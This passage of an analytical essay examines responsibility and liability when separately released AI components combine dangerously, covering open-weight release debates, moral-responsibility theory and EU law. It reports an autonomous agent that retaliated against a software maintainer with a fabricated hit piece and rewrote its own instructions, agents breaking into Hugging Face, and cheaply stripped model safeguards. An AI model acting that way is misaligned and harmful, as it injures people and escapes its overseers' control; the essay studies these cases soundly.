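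People can correct for the curse if they know about it. A sensible bidder at an auction offers less than an item seems to be worth, because the winner is usually whoever overestimated it most. Similarly, a developer can ask what it would mean to be the only one who thinks a release is safe. Under one set of assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a person deciding alone should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above 0, but that this threshold should rise to 0.54 for each of two people and to 1 for each of four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* treats the curse as a problem for naive agents rather than for everyone.

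A developer can make that correction only if it recognises the situation and has some idea of how many others could act. Group B may do neither. It may have thought carefully about its algorithm, and even asked other experts, without anyone mentioning a system like Group A's.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises a different objection, that people who act alone often do good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with access to them would presumably have refused. They reply that successes may be easier to remember, and that acting alone may have been useful mainly because people in the past were too deferential. The objection has some force for ordinary research but much less for an irreversible release that might end in extinction, because the historical record can't contain any mistakes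 of that kind.

### How far the comparison with carbon emissions goes

Carbon emissions and AI releases both benefit whoever makes them, while the harm falls mostly on others. Suppose ten countries each gain 3 by emitting, and each country's emissions cause 10 of damage, split equally among all ten. A country bears only 1 of the damage it causes, so it is better off by 2 if it emits, and every country does. Each then ends up with 3 − 10 = −7, but would have had 0 if none had emitted.

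Emissions add together, so if nine of the ten countries stop, nine-tenths of the damage disappears. A dangerous combination, by contrast, may need one particular part. If ten groups could supply that part and nine hold back, their restraint achieves nothing when the tenth releases it. But if only one group could supply it, that group can prevent the disaster by itself, which no single emitter can do.

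Another of Bostrom and colleagues' examples better fits a missing part that several developers could supply. Twenty countries can each cool the planet alone by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead and the temperature drops by almost 1°C.

Governments also know the rough effect of a tonne of carbon dioxide and can count tonnes, but there is no comparable unit for published algorithms. The carbon comparison fits Critch's production web, where each automated company adds a little to a shared burden, better than it fits Groups A and B, where the decisive release might be the only one that matters.

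### The case for open release

So far each release has brought its developer a private gain of 3 and other people only danger. This leaves out the benefits that open release can bring to many people besides the developer. According to MIT Technology Review's account of the debate, as summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), businesses and researchers like open models because they cost less and because users can run, retrain and combine them on their own computers. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change said the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power.

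Openness also allows scrutiny, because outsiders can look for a dangerous combination only if they can get its parts. If developers kept the components closed, people might not discover the danger in time. But an integrator gets the parts on the same day as the researchers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) accepts that releasing weights can advance safety research but warns that developers can't take them back if later improvements make the model more dangerous than its tests suggested.

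A recent incident illustrates the argument from defence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's response team wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that commercial models refused because the requests contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran itself. This is only one incident, and Commey points out that nobody measured how much difference the model made.

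Commey argues that withholding a model delays only the people who have no other way to get a similar one. A state agency might steal the weights or use a foreign model, but a small hospital's security team can't. In Commey's illustrative figures, a sophisticated attacker has about a 61% chance of obtaining a substitute within a year and a defender about 50%, so a release raises the defender's chance of having such a model by slightly more. Casual attackers gain the most because they have almost no alternatives.

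Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 sets of assumptions and found that none was always best. Open weights with safeguards did best in 43.6% of them, early access for selected defenders followed by public release in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3%, and open weights with few restrictions in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities. With a wider range of assumptions, permanent control was best almost as often as open weights with safeguards.

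Open weights also let attackers avoid being watched. A hacker who uses a closed model risks being noticed by its owner. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that this risk helped limit attackers' use of capable agents until GLM-5.2 removed it. The defensive argument is weakest for prepotent AI, because defenders would have to use the components before they combined into an unstoppable system.

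Private incentives can also produce too little openness. As Commey notes, a company that sells access to a closed model protects its revenue by withholding the weights, even when releasing them would do more good than harm. A company that releases its weights may gain customers for its other products, set a technical standard or make a competitor's product less valuable, while other people bear the harm from misuse. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that run open models, wants the United States to develop more of them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, favours more caution. These interests don't make either of them wrong, but they mean that neither company's preference is good evidence of what is best for everyone.

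Governments face similar incentives. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States should develop safer open-weight models because it will otherwise leave the field to China, which already makes most of the capable ones. In a July 2026 speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for countries to "encourage open source and openness". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi also called for security and control in that speech, and concludes that China has not settled how to balance these with openness.

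### The chance that someone else will publish

The argument for release most relevant to the game is that another developer will soon publish the same thing. In 2026 this nearly happened with a model that Anthropic had withheld as too dangerous.

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) called "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". The company gave it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing rather than releasing it generally. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained that their main concern was the model's ability to turn separate software flaws into complete attacks.

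Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights. It said the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and needed more safeguards, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). In the meantime, only selected security partners had access, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying open weights. Z.ai published the weights two weeks later, on 28 August.

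Anthropic then tested GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the open model built a complete attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos. On a harder set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos at 6%, while GLM-5.2 completed none. Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards cost about $1,200.

So a nearly equivalent capability was public 143 days after Anthropic's announcement. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in cyber capability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) had warned a year earlier that one company could freely publish what another considered too dangerous, because the industry had no common standard for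 open release.

GLM-5.3 makes the argument that someone else will publish soon look fairly realistic, and that argument can persuade even a fully informed group. Anthropic's restraint still served a purpose, since defenders had almost five months to find and fix flaws. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 itself, so this isn't a case of uncoordinated development.

Suppose a group knows that its component has a 5% chance of completing a system that would cause the group a loss of 1,000. The expected loss of 50 far exceeds the gain of 3 from releasing the component, so the group should hold back. But if it is 95% sure that somebody else will soon publish an equivalent component, its own release adds only 5% of that expected loss, or 2.5, and releasing becomes worthwhile. This calculation doesn't settle whether the release would be morally excusable. It also ignores the value of the delay from holding back, which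 could be considerable if people used the time to prepare.

The belief that others will publish can be self-fulfilling. If five groups each hold it, all five may release a component that each would have withheld if it had trusted the rest. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but who each go after a hare if they suspect the others will leave. *GT-HarmBench* applies the Stag Hunt to the adoption of safe practices.

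A Stag Hunt is easier to solve than a Prisoner's Dilemma because a group that expects the others to hold back has no reason to release. Credible promises could therefore be enough if every group understands the danger, but if one of the five thought its component was safe, it would see no reason to make the promise.

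## Whether anyone is morally responsible

A group that publishes its component because a rival would soon have done the same can still be responsible for the outcome, though it may feel that the outcome isn't its fault. Critch and Krueger seem to offer that feeling some support when they write that one could argue that neither Group A nor Group B was "solely responsible" for the dangerous system, but a group can be responsible without being solely responsible. Suppose a bank vault opens only with two keys, and the two officers who hold them both turn their keys for a thief. Both officers are responsible for the theft, and neither is less guilty because the other took part.

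Whether Groups A and B have a better defence than the officers depends on what "responsible" means. Four meanings matter here:

- Causal responsibility means that someone's action helped to produce the outcome.
- Blame means that the person deserves criticism for it.
- A duty to prevent means that the person ought to stop the outcome from happening. It exists before any harm does.
- Accountability, as the political scientist Mark Bovens defined it in 2007, is a relationship in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to a "forum", such as a court, a regulator or the public. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the party may face consequences.

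A person can be responsible for a harm in one sense but not in another. A careful driver who hits a child running out from behind a parked van causes the injury but isn't to blame. A fire inspector has a duty to prevent fires that other people would start. A minister may have to answer to parliament for the mistake of an official the minister has never met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people frequently confuse responsibility with liability, the legal question of who has to pay.

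### Which groups caused the danger

The usual test of causation, the but-for test, asks whether the outcome would have happened without a particular action. In the original example, both releases count as causes, because Group A's system could not have become prepotent without the ability it got from Group B's algorithm, and nothing else would have used the algorithm that way.

The but-for test fails when several groups supply the same part. Suppose Groups B, C and D each publish an algorithm that is enough to give Group A's system the dangerous ability, and the system learns from all three. If any one of the three groups had not published, the system would still have become dangerous. By the but-for test, then, none of them caused the danger, even though the system would have stayed safe if none of them had published.

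Legal theorists have a better test for such cases, the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An action is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome, and without it the set would not have been enough. Group A's system and Group B's algorithm were enough together, but the system alone was not, so Group B's release is a cause. The same reasoning applies to C and D.

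| What happened | Causes by the but-for test | Causes by the NESS test |
|---|---|---|
| A's system needed B's algorithm | A and B | A and B |
| A's system used algorithms from B, C and D, any of which was enough | A | A, B, C and D |
| A's system used only B's algorithm, but would otherwise have used C's or D's | A | A and B |

In the last case, C and D escape responsibility because the system never used their work. That may be luck, since they did exactly what B did.

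The NESS test also helps with the production web. Even if none of its companies is "primarily causally responsible", as Critch wrote, each can still be a cause under the test. But the test is too broad, because the chip maker, the power company and everyone whose earlier work the system needed also count as causes. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) found about 9,700 organisations linked to AI development and use in public documents. Many of them would presumably be causes of any dangerous system, though most are plainly not to blame for it.

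The two tests also apply to a question that Critch and Krueger left open, whether System A "brings about" unsurvivable conditions if it builds System B and System B creates them. Under both tests, it does, provided that System B would not have existed otherwise. But Critch and Krueger point out that anyone making a scientific claim that a system will not bring about such conditions must first define "bring about".

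If the definition covered only what a system does itself, a developer could truthfully certify System A as safe while System A was building System B, and the certificate would be worthless. If it covered everything System A's products do, even after strangers have altered them, no honest developer could sign the certificate. A sensible compromise might cover what the products do until someone else substantially changes them. This would deal with a system that builds its own successor, but it would not settle the case of Groups A and B, where the decisive change came from outside.

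### The argument that no one is to blame

The idea of a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004, supports the view that nobody is to blame for the combined system. As Krook (2026) summarises the idea in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, manufacturers are normally responsible for defects in their products, but a learning machine may act in ways that its manufacturer can neither foresee nor control. Society then has to ban the machine or accept that no one is responsible for what it does. This problem can arise even if the machine has a single maker.

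The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. Thompson (1980) discussed the problem as it arises in government, where many officials contribute to each decision. In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing, where she listed it as the first of four barriers to accountability. The others were treating harmful errors as mere bugs, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it.

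Groups A and B face both problems, since two groups contributed and a learning system then did something that may have surprised them. The argument for a gap goes like this:

1. Requirement: people are to blame for an outcome only if they controlled it and foresaw it.
2. Control: no contributor controlled the whole system.
3. Foresight: no contributor foresaw what the whole system would become.
4. Conclusion: no contributor is to blame for the outcome.

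The conclusion follows from the premises, but "control" can mean two things. If it means the power to produce the outcome alone, the requirement is false, because it would excuse the two bank officers. If it means the power to prevent the outcome, the requirement is more plausible, but then the claim about control is false, because Group A could have prevented the accident by holding back its system, and Group B by holding back its algorithm. The claim is true only when the parts are interchangeable, because then B, C and D each lack the power to prevent the outcome.

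The requirement should also be weakened from "foresaw" to "could reasonably have foreseen". A driver who never checks the mirror doesn't foresee the collision but is still to blame for it. The two groups are in different positions under this weaker requirement. Group A built a system that learns from what strangers publish, so it could expect the system to learn something important one day, even if it couldn't know what. Group B published a method that anyone might use, and it couldn't examine every system that might learn from it.

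Matthias's argument has a similar weakness. A manufacturer that can't predict what its machine will do can still predict that it will be unpredictable, and chooses to release it anyway. But nearly any new product might go wrong somehow, so if a vague awareness of risk were enough for blame, everyone who ever released one would be blameworthy. Blame depends on how likely and how serious the danger seemed, and on how burdensome a precaution would have been. One precaution for Group A would have been to require a person's approval before the system adopted an outside method.

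Some kinds of ignorance are no excuse. Any members of the two groups who saw the danger can't claim ignorance, and if they warned their managers, their group can't easily claim it either. A group is also to blame for its ignorance if it skips an affordable safety test because most of the benefit would go to other people.

Even if every premise were true, the argument would show only that no one is to blame for the whole outcome. People could still be to blame for their own part in it. Thompson took this approach to government officials. He argued that it is better than two more familiar approaches, hierarchical responsibility, which blames whoever is in charge, and collective responsibility, which blames the group, because both distort the idea of responsibility. Thompson instead judged each official by what they contributed (the causal criterion) and whether they acted willingly (the volitional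 criterion). Each criterion has its own excuses, which may reduce or remove responsibility.

The hierarchical answer doesn't apply to Groups A and B, because nobody is in charge of both. Collective responsibility is harder to dismiss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* asks how we can refuse to hold groups responsible for serious harm that is "genuinely the product of many hands" and still hope to prevent it. But Groups A and B were never a single group that could make decisions together.

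The philosopher Virginia Held offered a way round this in 1970. She argued that a random collection of strangers, such as the passengers in a subway car where one person attacks another, can be responsible for failing to organise themselves if the need to do so is obvious. If so, Groups A and B may be responsible for failing to coordinate. But the need may have been less obvious to them. The passengers can see the victim, whereas a developer may never have heard of the system that its algorithm will complete.

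So the gap is real in at least one case, where every contributor took reasonable care and the disaster happened anyway. Unforeseeable accidents happen in other fields too, so this isn't a paradox. More likely, several people would have been slightly careless. Each would be to blame for a small fault, but that blame would seem absurdly small next to the harm.

### "My part makes no difference"

Groups B, C and D could also argue that the outcome would have been the same without them. The philosopher Derek Parfit tested this excuse in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with an imaginary case. A thousand torturers have one victim each. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and although no single turn makes a noticeable difference, the victim ends up in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer just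 as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

Parfit concluded that an act that harms no one can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Otherwise, Parfit's torturers could have made themselves innocent by reorganising their work so that no one's part made a difference.

The torturers' small contributions resemble those of the companies in the production web. An interchangeable algorithm makes a large but replaceable contribution, and Parfit's principle covers it too, since B, C and D together supplied the ability. However, the torturers know what the button does and that others are pressing it. A group that publishes an algorithm may not know what it will help make possible or that others are contributing, and it would be harsh to condemn the group because its algorithm belongs to a set of releases it had no reason to think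 about.

Another reply is that nobody can be certain of making no difference. The group in the earlier calculation, which was 95% sure of a substitute, found a gain of 3 worth taking only because it ignored other people's losses. If ten parties would each lose 1,000 in a disaster, and the component has a 5% chance of completing the dangerous system, the release adds a total expected loss of:

10 × 1,000 × 5% × 5% = 25

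A group that gave everyone's losses the same weight as its own would therefore not publish. The gain of 3 would exceed the added loss only if the group were more than 99.4% sure of a substitute, and a group that wants to publish is not the best judge of whether it is that sure. If a substitute were certain, this reply would fail and only Parfit's would remain.

### When the integrator is an AI system

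Many people would hold the integrator responsible because it was the last party to make a free choice and the only one that had all the parts. This view is convincing for a start-up that joins two components without running the tests that any competent firm would run. But the integrator's responsibility doesn't automatically clear the suppliers. A chemical company that knows its customer is making a bomb can't excuse itself by pointing out that the customer assembled it.

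In Critch and Krueger's example, Group A's system makes the last choice. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, argue that blaming such a system is pointless because AI systems can't experience punishment or remorse, and they believe better engineering can't change this. One of the AI professionals they interviewed compared the situation to a dog bite, where the victim sues the owner and not the dog. The claim about engineering is a strong one to make about systems nobody has built yet, but the comparison seems fair for current agents.

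Holding the last human in the chain responsible can be a serious mistake. Krook mainly discusses AI agents that hire people through online platforms to do physical jobs, such as delivering a package. If the agent is organising a crime, the courier may be both the last human to act and the one who knows least about it.

A better candidate for moral responsibility is whoever allowed the system to combine things without supervision. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, supports this approach by arguing that a model's judgment comes from the people who produced its training data, ranked its answers, wrote its guiding principles and set the thresholds for testing it. Singhal borrows the sociologist Bruno Latour's example of a speed bump, which keeps slowing cars long after the engineer has gone home. Saying that a model "went rogue" overlooks the people who shaped its judgment. A model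 can cause harm, even autonomously, without being solely responsible for it.

Taken literally, this would spread responsibility to everyone whose writing ended up in the training data. Singhal avoids this by holding people responsible according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. By these criteria, most of the responsibility belongs to the people in Group A who let the system adopt outside methods. They knew about the practice, had the authority to restrict it and could have switched the system off. Group B knew its algorithm but had no authority over anyone else's system. If customers run the system on their own computers, part of Group A's responsibility passes to those who turn on automatic installation.

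### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

An incident in February 2026 tested this reasoning on a small scale. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. The project requires every code submission to involve a person who understands the new code. An OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change anyway, and Shambaugh rejected it.

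The agent then looked up Shambaugh's past work and personal information and published an article alleging prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh writes that the article presented invented details as facts. Shambaugh also points out that no central company could shut such agents down, because the free software that runs them was already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers.

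The agent's operator came forward six days later, still anonymous. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces Shambaugh's post about the operator's account. The operator had set up the agent as "a kind of social experiment", with instructions to fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. When the agent reported a comment from another user, the operator usually told it to reply without asking. The operator also switched between models from several providers, so no one company could see everything the agent was doing.

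The agent's personality file contained the instruction "Don't stand down", a description of the agent as a programming god, and an invitation to rewrite the file. The operator didn't know when some of the lines had appeared, and denied ordering the article or reading it before publication. Shambaugh thought it 75% likely that the agent had acted without direction, 20% likely that the operator had ordered or approved the article attacking him, and 5% likely that a human had written it without any agent. These are the victim's own estimates, based partly on an anonymous statement that nobody could verify.

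Even if the operator told the truth, they could have read the article before it went out, and could have stopped the agent on any of the six days that followed. An operator who tells an opinionated agent to answer strangers without asking first can also foresee some sort of trouble, if not this particular article. These points count against the argument for a responsibility gap, that no one is to blame because no one controlled or foresaw the attack. The companies that supplied the models each saw only part of the agent's activity, and their share of the blame seems much smaller.

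So somebody was to blame but could not be held to account. Shambaugh had no one to question for six days, and no forum could impose consequences because the operator never gave a name. The public acted as a forum of sorts, but not a very reliable one. Nguyen and colleagues report Shambaugh's estimate that about a quarter of the online comments sided with the agent, mainly in discussions that linked directly to its blog.

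This case shows how combining components from several suppliers can hide who is in charge of the whole system. Uncoordinated development did not create a new dangerous capability here, since a single model with access to a blog could have written the same article.

### Conditions that defeat accountability

Nguyen and colleagues used the Shambaugh incident to illustrate a broader claim. Most earlier research treated failures of accountability as obstacles that better standards or audits could remove. They argue that some arrangements of people, software and institutions make accountability impossible, however hard anyone tries. They developed a list of such conditions as follows:

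1. They searched for academic papers on unaccountable AI, followed the citations in the relevant ones, and analysed 15 papers in detail.
2. They compared the conditions in these papers with 27 interviews with AI professionals: 13 technical, 7 legal and 7 who work on AI in its social context. Two conditions came only from the interviews. One was that the people who build AI systems are often unaware of the standards that apply to them.
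3. They turned the resulting 20 conditions into 20 questions and answered them for OpenClaw, using the project's documentation, Shambaugh's account and an independent security analysis.

They detected 17 of the 20 conditions in OpenClaw. The three they didn't detect were people deferring too readily to the AI's judgment, claims that AI is too complex to govern, and pressure to put profit first.

Nguyen and colleagues describe four forms of the problem of many hands and find all of them in OpenClaw. Responsibility can get lost within an organisation, and OpenClaw has hundreds of contributors but no designated owner. It can get lost between organisations, and OpenClaw's five layers of suppliers share a licence that disclaims all liability. It can get lost when agents create or alter agents, as when MJ Rathbun could edit its own personality file. Finally, a powerful company may escape accountability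 for what happens downstream, which Nguyen and colleagues say of OpenAI, the supplier of OpenClaw's reasoning ability.

The figure of 17 out of 20 is less damning than it sounds. At least three of the questions ask whether the AI is a legal person, whether it has the characteristics of a natural person, and whether it can understand or learn from consequences. A spam filter would fail these too. Such failures are reasons not to hold the software accountable, but people can still question the operator of an agent that can't feel remorse. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose an unusually autonomous system, which may have raised the count, and that they relied on only three public sources.

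Nguyen and colleagues claim only that accountability is impossible while the current arrangement lasts. They accept that new rules, redesigned liability or different incentives could change most of the conditions. Only the conditions that stem from what AI systems lack cannot be changed, and even then a government can make a human liable regardless of fault. A court also need not find a sole culprit before someone has to pay, because joint and several liability lets a victim claim the whole loss from any one responsible party.

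### Who ought to prevent the harm

Experts are much less doubtful about who should act beforehand. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, held in three rounds between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The experts rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing each of 24 risks, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

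Experts gave developers of general-purpose AI a median rating of 4 or 5, highly to primarily responsible, for nearly all 24 risks. They gave governments, regulators and standards bodies similar ratings for most of the risks. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received a 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. The experts could give several actors the top rating for the same risk, so they didn't have to assign responsibility to only one.

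These ratings don't contradict Nguyen and colleagues, because the ratings concern a different kind of responsibility. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, and asked who should address a risk, not who would deserve blame afterwards. An expert could consistently believe both that developers have a duty to prevent a disaster and that nobody could hold them to account if they failed.

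But a duty to prevent harm weakens the argument for a gap in blame. If Group A had a duty to investigate what its system might learn from other people's releases, and didn't, it can't use its failure to foresee the result as an excuse. The duty has to be reasonable, because no developer can investigate every algorithm that anyone might publish.

The survey is evidence of what experts believe, but a majority can be wrong about a moral question. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and 79% of the participants came from Europe or North America. The experts gave a single rating for responsibility, so their answers don't show whether they thought a party had an obligation or merely the means to help. They agreed more about which parties were most and least responsible than about which were moderately responsible.

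The study's seven categories are also hard to apply to Groups A and B. Group A probably counts as a developer of general-purpose AI if its system can do many kinds of work. Group B published an algorithm and may never have built or run an AI product, so it might count as a specialised developer or fit none of the categories. The study therefore gives Group A a clear duty but gives little guidance on Group B, whose release completed the dangerous system.

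Saeri and colleagues see both a benefit and a danger in shared responsibility. If developers, deployers and users all take precautions, one may catch what another misses. But a responsibility shared by many can become one that nobody accepts, especially when being cautious puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. Developers under that pressure may also lobby governments for weaker rules, so developers and governments, who have the greatest duty, could fail together. Saeri and colleagues conclude that the primary responsibility should stay with general-purpose developers and governments, and that everyone else's precautions should add to theirs without replacing them.

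## How law divides liability among contributors

People injured by a combined system need someone a court can order to compensate them, and general agreement about who should have acted doesn't give them that. To see how the law would treat Groups A and B, suppose a milder version of the original accident. Group A's system adopts Group B's algorithm, becomes much better at breaking into computers and shuts off the heating in a large city in winter. Some residents fall ill, pipes burst in their homes and businesses close for a week, but the city recovers and its courts stay open.

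The law doesn't treat Group A's system as a person, so nobody can sue it. The residents could sue Group A, Group B or both. They could claim negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care, or product liability, which often doesn't require carelessness.

### Negligence claims against the two groups

In American and English law, a negligence claim generally requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, a causal link to the harm, and harm of a foreseeable kind. Both releases helped cause the heating failure, so causation isn't the main obstacle in principle, but it could still be hard to prove. The residents would need records of what the system learned and when, which Group A holds.

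Foreseeability gives both groups a better defence. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that people are responsible for a failed machine or a human agent only if they neglected precautions against foreseeable risks. They cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who thinks many and perhaps most AI errors are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable or transparent. Group A could say it had never heard of Group B's algorithm, but courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events, and Group A let its system learn from strangers. Group B has a stronger case, unless some of its members foresaw this use of the algorithm and said nothing.

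Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that a foreseeability requirement suits AI agents, because their behaviour is so unpredictable. Kolt looks for guidance in the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. An employer can be liable for carelessly selecting, training or supervising an agent, and a similar rule for AI would cover Group A's failure to supervise what its system adopted. Another part of agency law makes employers less liable the less they control the agent. Applied to AI, it would perversely reward Group A for not supervising its system.

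Group B could also argue that an intervening act broke the chain of causation, because its algorithm did nothing until Group A's system used it. Courts tend to accept this argument when the later act was extraordinary and reject it when the act was a foreseeable response to what the defendant did. Publishing an algorithm invites people to use it, so Group B can hardly call the use extraordinary, though it could argue that the result was. The argument would be stronger if a criminal had combined the parts on purpose.

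Group B may not even have owed a duty. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and eating poisonous ones. A US federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy and that the ideas in a book are not a product, though it suggested that software might be. Group B's liability could therefore depend on whether it published its idea as a paper describing an algorithm, which resembles the encyclopedia, or as a program ready to install, which is closer to a product.

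### Rules for several defendants

Suppose the residents win against both groups. Their losses come to $10 million, and the court assigns 70% of the responsibility to Group A and 30% to Group B, a handful of students with no money. Under joint and several liability, the residents can collect all $10 million from Group A, which can then try to recover $3 million from the students. Under several liability, Group A owes only $7 million and the residents bear the other $3 million. American states differ on which rule they apply. Since 1986, California has kept joint liability for economic losses but not for pain and suffering.

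Other rules help claimants who can't tell which defendant caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the same direction and one of them hit a third man in the eye. The California Supreme Court held both liable unless one could prove that the other had fired the shot.

The same court extended the idea in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, which could cause cancer years later in the daughters of women who took it. About 200 companies had made DES, and Sindell couldn't discover whose pills her mother had taken. The court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it could prove it hadn't made those pills. In 1988 the court added that no maker had to cover another's share.

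| Rule | What a defendant owes | Whom the claimant must find |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | The whole loss | One liable party able to pay |
| Several liability | Its own share | Every liable party, each able to pay |
| *Summers v. Tice* | The whole loss, unless it proves that another defendant caused the harm | All the possible culprits, at least one able to pay |
| Market-share liability | A part of the loss equal to its market share | Makers of a substantial share, each able to pay |

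These rules all require an identifiable defendant who has money. Joint and several liability is the easiest for the residents to use, since they would need only Group A to meet that requirement.

Market-share liability probably wouldn't extend to interchangeable components. In the earlier case of Groups B, C and D, suppose that no record showed whose algorithm the system used. The three algorithms would differ and each would be harmless alone, whereas DES pills all had the same formula and were dangerous on their own. Free downloads also don't produce sales figures. Even if a court accepted download shares of 60%, 30% and 10% as market shares, the residents would lose a tenth of that part of the award if nobody could trace Group D.

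### Roles under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, creates duties that regulators enforce. It gives injured people no right to sue, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents*, but injured people can still sue under other laws. Under the Act, Groups A and B would have to take precautions and give information to regulators and business customers, but they would not owe the residents compensation.

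The Act distinguishes between providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, AI systems are often built on them, and deployers use the systems. If several organisations develop a model together, the coordinator is typically the provider, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, but Groups A and B have no coordinator. Group A could well be a provider of both a model and a system. Group B's algorithm is neither, so the Act appears to require nothing of Group B.

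Under guidelines summarised in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model can become its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. The new provider then has to document only the modification. Freshfields explains that if the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. The guidelines aren't binding on courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

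This test is badly suited to uncoordinated development. The fine-tuning methods that Davidson and colleagues surveyed usually took less than 1% of the original training compute, so most would have to be over thirty times larger to count. Voting schemes like MAKER and most scaffolds involve no training, so they can't reach the threshold however much they improve a model's abilities. A threshold based on the change in dangerous ability would fit better, but that change is harder to measure than compute. The Commission defends the high threshold as a way to let most developers build on existing models without a heavy burden.

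Open-source models get further exemptions. Their providers need not prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for businesses that build on the model, and providers outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. To qualify, the model's licence must allow free access, use, modification and distribution, and the provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The provider must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. None of the exemptions covers a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate models trained with less compute. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, although those whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027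 to comply.

The Act treats complete systems differently from models. Someone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk, for example by using it in education or the courts, takes over as its provider. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires the original provider to help the new one by supplying technical documentation, describing known failures and giving access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk uses. The amendment took effect on 27 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, as White & Case report in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

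A code of practice for models with systemic risk comes closest to creating a duty to consider combinations. Companies that follow it must evaluate their models together with tools and scaffolds, and leave a safety margin for later capability improvements. If Group A had signed, it would at least have had to consider what somebody might add to its model. The code is voluntary, but a company that rejects it must comply with the Act another way.

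Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the tools agents use pose the Act's hardest problem of many hands. The makers of these tools can greatly increase what an agent can do, but they are often not providers of models or AI systems. The Act mostly leaves them to be governed by contracts with the providers of high-risk systems, and the EU's AI Office may draft voluntary terms for those contracts. The argument seems right for most skills on ClawHub, which consist largely of written instructions. It is weaker for a tool that contains its own model, because that tool might itself count as an AI system.

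Even if every supplier had a perfect contract with its customer, no one would see how all the systems interact. Gardhouse and colleagues write that when many agents interact, regulators need information that no single company has. They suggest pooling existing reports in the AI Office as a start, but someone there would still have to notice that two unremarkable reports describe parts that fit together.

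### The revised Product Liability Directive

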